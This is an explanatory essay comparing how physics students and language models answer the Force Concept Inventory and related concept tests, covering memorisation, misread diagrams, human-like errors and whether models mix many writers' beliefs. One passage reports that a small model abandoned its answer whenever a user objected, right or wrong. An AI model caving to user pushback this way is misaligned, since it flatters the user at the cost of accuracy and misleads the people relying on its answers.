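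A person or system lacks the mechanism of a bicycle if it has no representation of how the pedals, chain and back wheel affect one another. One test is to ask what would happen if the chain snapped. The correct answer is that the pedals would turn without driving the wheel, and the bicycle would coast to a stop on level ground. Lawson's non-experts probably lacked at least part of this representation, since telling them to think about how the parts work did not reduce their errors.

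People can also have the right knowledge and fail to apply it. Lawson, a regular scuba diver, describes swimming out to a boat to collect weight belts for herself and two friends. She knew her own belt was adjusted so that she could only just float. She put it on, took another in each hand, got into the water and sank. She nearly drowned before dropping the two extra belts. Afterwards she could easily explain why she had sunk, so her mistake did not mean that she lacked a model of how weights behave in water.

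GPT-4o's failure on the grids might have been of this kind. To test whether it had failed to recall what it knew, Yu and colleagues had it describe each of the four concepts before choosing. Its score on a set of core grids used for development fell from 52.3% to 46%, so recall was not the main difficulty. Either it could not connect the descriptions to the grids, or it had no model of the physics they described. A further test could show it a grid with a falling block and ask for the next grid, without mentioning any concept. If it could predict the block's motion in many new arrangements but could not name the concept, it would have a model of falling in the grids and lack only the connection to the word "gravity".

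## How do students and language models score on the Force Concept Inventory?

The Force Concept Inventory is the best-known test of whether students understand Newton's mechanics, and since 2023 researchers have also given it to language models. It is a concept inventory, a multiple-choice test whose wrong options, or distractors, come from known misconceptions. Its 30 questions need no calculation and have five options each, so guessing gives a score of about 20%. Recent models score higher than the average student who has taken a physics course, but they lose marks on different questions than students do.

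### How the test was built

The Force Concept Inventory grew out of work by Ibrahim Halloun and David Hestenes at Arizona State University. For *The Initial Knowledge State of College Physics Students* (1985), they gave versions of an earlier test to more than 1,000 college students. They first had students write their own answers, then turned the most common mistakes into options for a multiple-choice version. They also interviewed some of the students, who mostly stood by their choices and could give reasons for them.

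In a companion paper, *Common Sense Concepts about Motion*, Halloun and Hestenes catalogued the beliefs behind the mistakes. They judged that 65% of students thought mainly in terms of impetus and 17% mainly in Newton's terms. The other 18% thought more like Aristotle, who held that a body moves only while something pushes it. But almost every student mixed these ways of thinking, applying an idea in one situation but not in another. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer based the *Force Concept Inventory* (1992) on this catalogue, and the 30-question version dates from 1995.

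Question 7 shows how the distractors work. A steel ball on a string moves in a horizontal circle, the string breaks, and the student picks the ball's path from five drawings. West (2023), in *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4*, put the drawings into words for models that could not see them. He used compass directions, because a word like "tangential" might give the answer away. Suppose the ball is circling anticlockwise, seen from above, and is moving north when the string breaks. The centre of the circle is then to the west, and the options are:

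- *North, then curving west.* This is the circular version of the impetus belief.
- *Straight north.* This is correct, because nothing pulls the ball sideways once the string has broken.
- *Straight north-east.* The ball keeps its forward motion but also flies outwards, as if an outward force were acting on it.
- *East, then curving north.* The ball flies outwards first and then bends round.
- *Straight east.* The outward force takes over completely when the string stops holding the ball back.

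Passengers in a turning car feel thrown outwards, which may make the last three options tempting.

### Before and after a course

Richard Hake, in *Interactive-Engagement versus Traditional Methods* (1998), compared physics courses by their normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that a class achieves:

g = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

Crouch and Mazur's *Peer Instruction* (2001) reports that the average in a Harvard class rose from 71% to 85% in 1991. The class gained 14 of a possible 29 percentage points, so g was 0.48.

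Hake collected results from 62 courses with 6,542 students, some of whom had taken the earlier test. The 14 courses that relied mainly on lectures had an average gain of 0.23, while the 48 in which students discussed and worked on problems in class averaged 0.48. A class that started at 45% would finish at about 58% with the smaller gain and 71% with the larger. Teachers chose whether to send Hake their results, so courses that went badly may be missing.

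*Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues, 2025) lists two published averages for university students after a course, 56% and 66%. At those averages, a student still gets 10 to 13 of the 30 questions wrong.

### What the score measures

In *What Does the Force Concept Inventory Actually Measure?* (1995), Huffman and Heller used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of questions that the same people tend to get right. If students had a single concept of force, or a separate one for each of Newton's laws, their answers should have formed clear groups, but the groups were weak. Huffman and Heller suggested that the test may measure scattered pieces of knowledge and students' familiarity with particular situations.

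Hestenes and Halloun replied in the same year that the coherence belongs to Newton's theory and shouldn't be expected in the answers of people who haven't learned it. They took a score below 60% to mean that a student does not yet use Newton's concepts coherently, and 85% to mark mastery. They also thought that students who understand Newton's theory rarely choose a wrong option, while those who don't sometimes choose the right one for a bad reason, so a low score is more reliable than a high one.

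The two sides disagreed about the test but largely agreed that beginners' answers are inconsistent with one another. A total score of 60% could therefore come from many different sets of ideas, and it does not mean that a student has 60% of a theory.

Students' answers to individual questions are also unstable. In *The Puzzling Reliability of the Force Concept Inventory* (2011), Lasry, Rosenfield and colleagues gave the test twice in one week to 100 students, who had no mechanics lessons in between. The students changed 31% of their answers, but their total scores stayed about the same.

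Changing only the setting of a question has little effect on the average score. Stewart, Griffin and Stewart (2007), in *Context Sensitivity in the Force Concept Inventory*, rewrote ten of the questions with the same physics in different situations, and gave both versions to 647 students at the University of Arkansas. The share of correct answers changed by between −3 and +10 percentage points on individual questions, and the two versions' averages across the ten questions were within 3 points of each other. But the average would stay the same if 15% of students switched from right to wrong and another 15% switched the other way, so this result is compatible with Ranney's finding that most people draw different paths for a pendulum bob and a trapeze artist.

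### From words to screenshots

In 2023, West gave the inventory's 30 questions to two versions of ChatGPT as text only. GPT-3.5 got 15 right and GPT-4 got 28. If these were one student's scores before and after a course, the normalised gain would be 13/15, or 0.87, far above what a typical course achieves.

On question 7, GPT-3.5 correctly stated that the ball would leave along the tangent, but then said that the tangent for a ball moving north points east, and finally chose the path that curves west. GPT-4 reasoned that the ball was moving north and would therefore keep going north. West suggests that the word "tangential" often appears near descriptions of released balls in training text, while "north" does not. One of GPT-4's two errors was arguably not about physics. It chose an answer about a pushed box that would be right if air resistance mattered, and it answered correctly once West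 told it to ignore the air.

Later models can process pictures, so researchers began showing them the questions as students see them. Kortemeyer and colleagues gave GPT-4o screenshots of 54 physics inventories, in up to 35 languages. On the Force Concept Inventory it scored 74% in Portuguese but only 20% in Punjabi, which is no better than guessing. Babayeva, Dunlap and colleagues (2025), in *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI*, had GPT-4o translate the questions and then answer them as typed text with the pictures attached, and it scored 63% in Punjabi. The two studies also used different translations and instructions, but GPT-4o probably scored so low in the first largely because it had trouble reading Punjabi script in images.

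At the University of Edinburgh, Reid and Galloway (*Whither A.I. tutors in physics?*) repeated the English part of Kortemeyer and colleagues' test, asking each question ten times. GPT-4o again scored 69%, and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 86%. Gao, Merzdorf and colleagues (*An Assessment of ChatGPT 4o’s Performance on Mechanical Engineering Concept Inventories*) had two engineering professors mark GPT-4o's answers and explanations. Deutsch and Oca (*Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, 2026) gave GPT-5.1 20 of the 30 questions as screenshots and let it reply only with a letter. The table compares the English scores.

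| Model | Study | Form of the questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | West | Words only | 50% |
| GPT-4 | West | Words only | 93% |
| GPT-4o | Gao and colleagues | Text and pictures | 67% |
| GPT-4o | Reid and Galloway | Repeat of the screenshot test | 69% |
| GPT-4o | Babayeva and colleagues | Text and pictures | 77% |
| o1 | Babayeva and colleagues | Text and pictures | 84% |
| GPT-5.1 | Deutsch and Oca | Screenshots of 20 questions | 76% |
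| GPT-5.2 | Reid and Galloway | Repeat of the screenshot test | 86% |

GPT-4 has the highest score, 93%, though it is one of the oldest models in the table. Its test was easier because West had replaced the pictures with written descriptions.

### The same score for different reasons

Babayeva and colleagues sorted the questions by whether answering them requires the picture. GPT-4o and o1 each answered the 19 that don't require it correctly in all five attempts. On the 11 that do, GPT-4o scored 38% and o1 scored 56%. Gao and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o correctly answered all ten questions that have no picture and ten of the 20 that have one.

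A system that knew all the physics but could not see would get 19 questions right and guess on the 11 that need pictures. It would score about 71%, roughly the same as a student who has done fairly well in a physics course. But all its mistakes would come from not seeing the pictures, while the student's would mostly come from misunderstanding force and motion. Hestenes and Halloun's thresholds of 60% and 85% were set for people who can see the diagrams, so they mean little for such a system.

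For example, GPT-4 had answered question 7 correctly in words, but GPT-4o and o1 got it wrong every time when they saw the drawings. Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, then changed the question so that a different letter was correct, and asked each of eight OpenAI models 40 times. They tested GPT-5 and its two smaller versions at four levels of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. GPT-5 was right 80% of the time at medium effort and 77.5% at high effort. No other model or setting did better than 52.5%, and two never got it right.

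Yet all the models predicted in some form that the ball would fly off along a tangent. They then picked a drawing, usually asserting without explanation that it showed the tangent. Their stated physics was right, but their representation of the picture was wrong. A student who chose the same drawing would more likely have read the picture correctly and been wrong about the ball's path.

The team also gave each model a conversation in which it appeared to have already answered a question and the user objected and proposed another option. GPT-5-nano, the smallest version, adopted the user's option every time, whether that option was right or wrong. GPT-5 at high effort answered correctly in 79.5% of these conversations, about as often as before.

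Random variation explains little of the models' errors. Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 each of 20 questions 100 times. It was always right on 11 questions, right 98 times on each of three more, and never right on another three. On the remaining three, it was right 44% of the time on average. Even if its answers to the unstable questions were spread as evenly as possible over the options, fewer than 17% of its answers would differ between one run and the next. Lasry and colleagues' students changed 31% of their answers, so by this measure GPT-5.1 is more consistent than those students, including when it is wrong.

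Questions that a model gets wrong can be easy for students. GPT-5.1 answered one mechanics question incorrectly in most of its attempts. When Deutsch and Oca showed its wrong answer to 38 engineering students, 36 rejected it. Rejecting one answer is easier than choosing among five, but more of the students would probably have accepted the answer if it had reflected a common misconception.

### The newest models

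Published Force Concept Inventory scores for the strongest models of late 2026 are hard to find, so the best guide is how models do on other physics tests. In Yeadon's *When the Answer Is Free* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 94% on university textbook questions, compared with 23% for GPT-3.5. Bralin and Rebello (2026), in *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, gave the smaller model o4-mini 1,203 textbook problems. It solved 96% of the text-only problems and 79% of those with images. Stone, Zhang and Utter (2026), in *AI is ready, but are the students?*, found that GPT-5 scored 84% on a test about graphs of motion, compared with 43% for GPT-4. On one question, however, its score fell from about 82% to 40%, apparently because it misread the graphs in the answer choices.

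Low scores on harder physics tests are often due to flawed questions. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes an audit of physics benchmarks by experts at Yale, when GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 32% on one set of research-level problems. According to *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026), the experts examined 250 answers that had been marked wrong and found real physics errors in only 12. Scores as low as 30% rose to as much as 94% after the experts corrected the flawed questions. Models this good at advanced physics very probably know all the physics in the Force Concept Inventory, and they likely lose any remaining marks by misreading the pictures.

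### Memorised questions

A model might also do well because it has seen the test before. Suppose it has memorised the answers to 40% of the questions and would get 65% of questions right without relying on memory. It will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 79%. If someone rewrites the questions so that the memorised answers are useless, its score will fall to 65%.

West thought in 2023 that the Force Concept Inventory was probably not in the training text, because a large public collection of web pages used for training did not include the sites most likely to carry solutions. Kortemeyer and colleagues could not rule out that models had trained on the test, but point out that researchers usually publish the answer keys separately from the questions. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, in *Performance And Failure Modes Of AI Chatbots On A Novel Concept Inventory*, consider it likely that models have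 seen the public inventories, so they used a new one. The risk also grows with time. Newer models may have learned from West's paper, which contains a version of question 7 and its correct answer.

One way to check for memorisation is to reword questions without changing their meaning. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports such a test on 100 questions from a general exam covering subjects such as law, history and biology. GPT-4o scored 58.8% on the original wording and 67.7% on the paraphrases. A model that relied on remembered wording should have scored lower on the paraphrases. With 100 questions, some of the rise may be due to chance. A model could also pass this test by recognising a reworded question and recalling a stored answer.

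A stronger check is to change the physics in a question and leave the rest alone, so that a memorized answer becomes wrong. Babayeva and colleagues did this by accident. Question 9 is about the speed of a hockey puck after someone kicks it sideways. If the puck was moving at 3 metres per second and the kick alone would have given it 4, its new speed is √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres per second, less than the arithmetic sum of 7. Translations into several languages changed "arithmetic sum" to "vector sum" in two of the options, which made a different option correct. GPT-4o chose the newly correct option each time, whereas it would have chosen the old one if it had been reciting a memorized letter.

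Other mistranslations show that familiar wording still has some influence. In one question, a box slides to a stop on a floor, and translating the question into Somali and back added the word "smooth" to the floor's description. In physics problems, "smooth" usually means frictionless, which contradicts the rest of the question. Babayeva and colleagues suspect that the word was added because smooth floors are so common in such problems. GPT-4o then answered incorrectly without pointing out the contradiction.

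### Changed contexts for models and students

Reid and Galloway tested for memorisation by writing isomorphic versions of five questions. They chose questions that need no picture, so a wrong answer could not come from misreading one. GPT-4o had answered the original wording of all five correctly in all of Babayeva and colleagues' attempts, so there was plenty of room for its score to drop on the new versions. But with only five questions, a model that consistently failed one new version would lose 20 percentage points, no matter how often the researchers repeated the questions. Reid and Galloway conclude that AI models are now almost flawless on basic introductory physics, but that their reported confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since they sometimes report 99% confidence in answers that are never right.

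Small changes in wording hardly affect the stronger models. West replaced a boy throwing a steel ball with a girl tossing a rock, and made similar changes to other questions. GPT-4's answers almost never changed, while GPT-3.5's changed mostly on questions it was already getting wrong. Even translation, a bigger change, had little effect on GPT-4o. Across 53 languages, it got 18 of 1,007 answers wrong on questions that need no picture, and some of those were correct answers to a mistranslated question. Its score was about 2 percentage points below its perfect score in English, a gap similar to the differences that Stewart and colleagues found in students' averages.

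Questions that did not sound like physics problems gave GPT-4 more trouble. In one inventory question, two balls of different weights roll off a table at the same speed and land about equally far away. West turned this into a parent's story about pushing toy vehicles off a dining table, in which the bulky truck flew further than the small car. GPT-4 attributed this to the heavier truck's greater momentum and did not mention that the parent might have pushed it faster. West admits that this question is harder because it requires reasoning from the result to the cause, and he tried only three such prompts.

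A direct comparison would require giving a language model the same ten pairs of questions that Stewart and colleagues gave their students. If the model did worse on the new versions, it might have memorised the originals, or its world model might be fragmented.

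## Do language models make the same physics mistakes as people?

In 2023, language models seemed to share students' misconceptions. Wheeler and Scherr (2023), in *ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics*, gave ChatGPT standard questions about force and motion. They found that ChatGPT could state the right principle but often misapplied it, in many of the same ways as students. Newer models make far fewer mistakes, and most of the mistakes they still make are unlike students'.

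### Early signs of human-like errors

*ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*, a longer version of the study by Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt, gives examples of these mistakes. ChatGPT averaged 51% on the Force Concept Inventory. Asked about a sliding hockey puck that someone kicks sideways, it once added the two speeds without accounting for their directions, a common student error. Another time it treated the brief kick as a lasting force and said the puck would travel along a curve.

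Some of the other mistakes only looked like students' mistakes. When asked about a ball swung on a string that breaks, ChatGPT stated Newton's first law and said that the ball would leave along the tangent, but then added that the path would bend inwards because the person swinging the ball was also moving in a circle. Students who choose an inward curve usually think that the ball keeps some tendency to go round, whereas ChatGPT based its answer on an invented detail about the person. Wheeler and colleagues suspect that it had confused the question with one about orbits.

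ChatGPT's strengths also differed from a typical student's, though this is based on only four questions about each law. It got 88% on the questions about Newton's third law, which many students still get wrong after lessons on it, but only 19% on those about the second law.

Aldazharova, Issayeva and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI's problem solving in physics*, gave GPT-4 the inventory with its original figures. GPT-4 sometimes reasoned from impetus or misunderstood friction. But on questions with figures, it often reasoned correctly and still chose the wrong answer, which suggests it had trouble with the figures.

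### A test the models had not seen

Tufino and colleagues published the fullest recent comparison in August 2026. They tested three models on 21 questions about relative motion, such as how a falling apple moves as seen from an accelerating train. The questions were not yet public at the time. Each model answered every question 30 times from a screenshot, giving 1,890 answers in total. The researchers compared these with the answers of 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento, who had taken the test after being taught the subject.

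| | Average score | Questions always right | Questions right less than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 73% | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 85% | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 86% | 11 | 2 |
| Students | 62% | – | – |

The Gemini models reasoned before answering, so the fairest comparison is with GPT-5.2 at its higher reasoning settings. But the detailed study of GPT-5.2's errors used the version without reasoning.

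The researchers told each model to describe the picture, work through the physics and then choose an answer. They marked each response on whether the description was right, whether the physics was right, and whether the answer followed from what the model had written. Two researchers marked the same 180 responses and disagreed on only two. One researcher marked all the other responses.

All of Gemini 3 Flash's and Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers came from misdescribing the picture, although eight of Gemini 3 Pro's also contained faulty physics. GPT-5.2 without reasoning made errors of all three kinds.

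One question shows a drone flying at right angles to a boat's course and asks about the drone's speed as seen from the boat. That speed is always greater than the drone's own speed, because velocities at right angles combine as they do for the kicked hockey puck. About 84% of the students got this right, but GPT-5.2 without reasoning was wrong all 30 times. It answered that you would need to know the actual speeds.

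GPT-5.2 had misread the drawing and described the drone as flying partly along the boat's course. Its answer is correct for the scene it described. A drone flying at 4 metres per second, at 45 degrees to the boat's course, would appear to move at about 2.8 metres per second when seen from a boat travelling at 3, and at about 5.9 from a boat travelling at 8. A student who chose this option would be more likely to have done so because they didn't know how to combine velocities.

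Another failure came from the word "comoving". The English translation asked for the acceleration of a body in a reference frame comoving with it. The intended frame stays attached to the body, so the body's acceleration in it is zero. GPT-5.2 often took the word in a specialised sense, as a frame that matches the body's velocity only for an instant. Few first-year students would know enough physics to make this mistake. GPT-5.2 was right once in 30 attempts, but 80% of the time when the researchers replaced "comoving" with "attached".

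GPT-5.2 did get some physics wrong. For example, it was right 60% of the time on a question about a pendulum with a rigid rod that goes into free fall while swinging. To someone falling with the pendulum, the bob has no effective weight, and the rod keeps it moving in a circle at constant speed. When GPT-5.2 was wrong, it concluded that the circular motion could not continue, so the bob would move in a straight line, and then chose "parabolic motion" as the nearest option. Only about 31% of the students were right, but their most common wrong answer was different from GPT-5.2's.

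Allowing GPT-5.2 to reason raised its score on the pendulum question to 100% but left it near zero on the drone question. Tufino and colleagues infer that reasoning corrects faulty physics but not misread pictures. Their results only partly support this. GPT-5.2's errors were also mostly visual on a question about water in a container sliding down a frictionless slope, yet its score rose from 7% to 90% at high reasoning effort.

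### Do models choose the wrong answers that students choose?

When one of these models failed a question, it tended to choose the same wrong option repeatedly, while the students' wrong answers were more varied. The researchers measured this with Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers that went to each option. The entropy is 0 if all the answers are the same and 2 if they divide evenly among four options. Across the 21 questions, entropy was significantly lower for each model than for the students.

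This is weaker evidence about errors than it seems, because the measure includes correct answers. A model that always answers correctly has an entropy of 0. The researchers also compared one model answering 30 times with 267 students answering once each. A single student with a firm misconception might also give the same wrong answer 30 times.

The specific options the models chose are more informative. In ten cases, a model gave the same wrong answer to a question in more than a quarter of its attempts, and that answer was never the students' most common wrong answer. Picking wrong options at random would probably have produced two or three matches. The only matches were among errors the models made less often.

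The models' answers agreed with one another more than with the students'. On the drone question and one other, all three models had the same most common wrong answer, which differed from the students'. Tufino and colleagues treat such comparisons as descriptive, partly because the students took the test in Italian and the translation may have made some options more or less attractive.

### Everyday scenarios and other school subjects

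Models have made more human-like errors on short questions about everyday events. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models brief scenarios with two possible completions. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", because the soup is not on the stove. People averaged 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

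The model whose answers best matched people's, gemma-4-12b, averaged 61%. The researchers sorted the scenarios into 22 groups by topic and format, and the model tended to prefer the right answer more strongly in the groups where people were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, both people and the model did better when asked whether a distant city was still north of someone who had turned around than when asked the same about a painting.

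Changing one object could greatly change people's answers. When coffee was on the table, 79% correctly said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, so these were not careless slips.

The wrong answers may also reflect how people interpreted the story rather than what they believe about heat. People usually assume that a storyteller mentions a stove for a reason, and heating stew on a stove is more familiar than heating coffee on one. Someone could answer "warmer" because they thought Ali was heating the stew. A language model could learn to make the same assumption from text, so people and models could make the same error without sharing a belief about physics.

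Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the source of the resemblance in the models' attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Some heads responded mainly to particular objects, such as a painting or a mountain, and others to relations, such as "north of". Switching off the object-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance to people much more than switching off the others. The researchers conclude that people and models give similar answers because both match patterns, though they do not deny that either has world models. But switching off the object-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy more, so general damage may explain some of the lost resemblance.

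The strongest models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%. Their answers matched people's less closely because the models avoided many common human errors.

When language models get a multiple-choice question in a school subject wrong, they tend to choose the wrong option that students choose most often. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) reports that the smallest model tested, with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), did this in 51.6% of its errors, and one with 72 billion did so in 59.3%. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Both models answered by giving the letter of an option.

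Even students do not always choose the most popular wrong option. Suppose that half of those who get a question wrong choose one option, 30% another and 20% the third. A model that made errors exactly as students do would choose the favourite in 50% of its errors, so a figure between 50% and 60% could be a close match. But the smallest model chose the students' favourite almost as often as the largest did, so doing this must take little knowledge of the subject. The wording of an option may attract both students and models.

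Different models also tend to make the same errors, though this is easy to exaggerate. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies between proverbs, just over half of the wrong answers to an average Amharic question went to the same option, even though the models scored close to chance in that language. Each question has three wrong options, and *ADAGE* uses 33% as the figure for evenly spread errors. But with 14 models scoring near chance, about ten would be wrong on each question. If those ten each picked a wrong option at random, the most popular one would get about 49% of their choices on average, so a figure just above 50% is little evidence that the models share errors.

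According to *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026), different models also write wrong options that are similar to each other but generally unlike the ones people write.

### Predicting what people find hard

A model could know which questions people find hard even if it answers them correctly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, using 4,183 exam questions in medicine, English and mathematics whose difficulty was known from students' results. They asked 21 models to estimate how hard each question was. The average correlation between the models' rankings and the students' results was 0.28, where 1 would mean identical rankings. GPT-4.1 scored highest at 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 scored 0.34.

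The questions that models got wrong were an even poorer guide to which questions people find hard. Of the third of the medical questions that people found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by at least 90% of the models. This partly explains the low correlations, because it leaves few errors from which to rank the questions by difficulty.

The opposite pattern, in which most models failed a question that people found easy, occurred in at most 1.3% of the easiest third of questions in any subject. The drone question fits this pattern, probably because it depends on a drawing, whereas Li and colleagues had the models work from text.

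The models were not much better at predicting their own errors. Given a question it would get wrong and one it would get right, GPT-5 rated the first as harder 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling models to answer as weak students typically changed their scores by less than a percentage point.

### Can a test made for people measure a machine?

A short exam can reveal a person's understanding only if people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a rule f that classes each possible example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct rule. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that someone with an interpretation in F_h can answer correctly only if that interpretation is f*. Mancoridis and colleagues use "potemkin" for a failure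 by a system that has passed such a test.

Suppose there are only three kinds of student. One knows that a ball goes straight after leaving any curved path. Another thinks it always curves. The third knows that a ball goes straight when the string it is swinging on breaks, but thinks a ball curves after leaving a curved tube, however the question is worded. One question about a tube is enough to identify the student who understands. But a language model might answer the textbook version of the tube question correctly and fail when the same tube appears in a story about a toy. None of the three students would give that combination of answers, so a model tested only on the textbook version would wrongly pass.

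Mancoridis and colleagues show that keystones are valid for language models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models can hold, is the same as F_h, the set that people can hold. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a test works for models as long as no wrong interpretation in F_l passes it. A test made for people might therefore still detect a model's misunderstanding of motion, even if no person misunderstands motion in that way.

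The team considered whether their keystones, each a single definition, were too easy. When they also required correct answers to several questions about examples, the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. They also tested whether a model's answers were consistent. They asked it to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation which of the two it was. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent in 32% of cases, compared with under 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini.

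In a third, automated test, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers. About 31% of its grades differed from what they should have been. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But the rate also includes random slips. If a model understood every concept but wrote the answer it intended only 90% of the time and graded correctly only 90% of the time, with independent errors, 18% of its grades would still conflict.

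A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects to the assumption about people. It points out that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study did not give people the same tasks. The study includes examples of failures that it argues no person who understood the concept would make, but these do not show how often people fail. The post also complains that the study doubled its error rates. This is true for sorting examples, where the reported 0.55 means that models were wrong about 28% of the time. The 40% failure rates for producing and editing examples were not doubled.

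The assumption is especially doubtful in mechanics. A few questions can detect a single wrong theory of motion, but if people have hundreds of small ideas instead, a short test may misjudge them too. In one case, eight students seemed to share one meaning of force until researchers asked them about leaning blocks.

Requiring a model to be consistent would not solve the problem, because a consistent model may apply the same wrong idea every time. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten newer models on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.89 at recognising their own valid examples, but only 0.40 when they had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct and then answer it. In a set of medical cases, the more consistent models also repeated more of the mistakes that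 doctors had confirmed.

A machine can also fail a test made for people despite knowing the physics, as happened with the drone question, or pass one for the wrong reason, even in mechanics. On the frictionless water question, Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of 30 attempts but chose the right answer every time, because its mistake concerned one of the wrong options.

In another version of that question, friction slows the container, so the water's surface is less steep than the slope. On a 30-degree slope with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the surface tilts from horizontal by 30° − arctan 0.3, or about 13 degrees. GPT-5.2 without reasoning chose the right drawing once in 30 attempts. In that attempt, it wrote that the water would be steeper than the slope, which is impossible, and then chose the right drawing by misreading the drawings.

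## Do language models mix the beliefs of many people?

Recent language models rarely choose the wrong answers that students choose, but their inconsistency might still come from the people whose writing they learn from. These include physicists, students, novelists and online commenters, who disagree about how things move. According to the mixture hypothesis, a model contradicts itself because it has learned the belief systems of many such writers and draws on different ones for different answers.

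*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes prompting GPT-3 with a scene in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf being dropped in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected both to fall at the same rate. When the prompt described Pat as never having seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected the bowling ball to land first, and added that this was wrong.

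To show how training could produce this ability, Andreas invented an encyclopedia whose authors disagree. A third of them believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles and had it write new ones. Of the new articles, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, identified the kind of author partway through an article with 98% accuracy. Andreas argues that we should not expect a model trained on such conflicting text to have beliefs as a whole, and that only the authors it imitates have them.

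### The mixture as a sum

The hypothesis can be written as an equation:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(z | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, z), summed over all belief systems z

Here z might be Newton's mechanics or the impetus belief. The first factor is the model's weight on z given the prompt, and the second is the chance that someone who holds z would give this answer. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses an integral instead of a sum, and lets z include a speaker's emotions and goals as well as beliefs.

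Suppose a language model mixes two belief systems, with a weight of 0.7 on Newtonian physics and 0.3 on impetus theory, and that Newtonians always predict a straight path and impetus believers always predict a curved one. Someone asks about the curved tube in one chat and the ball on a breaking string in another. Both answers are Newtonian with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and both are impetus answers with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so they match 58% of the time. If the person asks both questions in one chat and the model keeps the same belief system, the answers always match.

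A model with a patchwork of separate ideas behaves differently because it gives each question its own stable answer. The table also includes a model that applies the right rule but makes random errors 30% of the time.

| | One question, asked repeatedly | Two questions, separate chats | Two questions, one chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 70% straight, 30% curved | Match 58% of the time | Always match |
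| Patchwork (straight for the string, curved for the tube) | Always the same answer | Never match | Never match |
| Correct rule with random errors | 70% straight, 30% curved | Match 58% of the time | Match 58% of the time |

Separate chats therefore cannot distinguish a mixture from random error. For that, both questions have to be in the same chat.

A belief system can persist in a chat even if the model hasn't committed to it, because the first answer becomes part of the prompt and changes the weight on each belief system. Suppose, more realistically, that impetus believers answer "curved" 90% of the time and Newtonians 5%. After one "curved" answer, the weight on impetus rises from 0.3 to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.035), or about 0.89. The chance of a second "curved" answer is then about 80%, compared with about 31% in a new chat.

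Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a model keeps many possible characters available and the conversation narrows them down. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that is supposed to be thinking of an object may not have chosen one. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the player regenerates the final reply, it sometimes names a different object that fits equally well.

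A model could also give matching answers in one chat by copying its earlier answer. A better test would follow the tube question with one where impetus theory gives an answer that looks quite different, such as a question about the forces on a tossed coin.

The hypothesis is also hard to refute because the weights can depend on the question. A question about a string might resemble a textbook, and one about a tube might resemble a beginners' forum. A mixture could then give the same stable, conflicting answers as a patchwork. The equation can fit almost any pattern of answers unless researchers can measure the weights separately.

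### Do beliefs come in whole systems?

If people's intuitive physics consists of many small ideas, as diSessa argues, then most writers who haven't studied mechanics are like the third kind of author in the encyclopedia. A model that imitated one of them perfectly would contradict itself within a single chat.

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested whether the way beliefs are distributed among writers affects what a model learns. They trained small networks on arithmetic by four invented writers, using symbols that each had a true and a false meaning. In one version, two writers were mostly right about every symbol and two were mostly wrong. In the other, each writer was right about different symbols. A probe was better at predicting whether the network's next answer would be true in the first version than in the second.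 The networks apparently learned to distinguish generally reliable writers from unreliable ones only when the training text contained both kinds.

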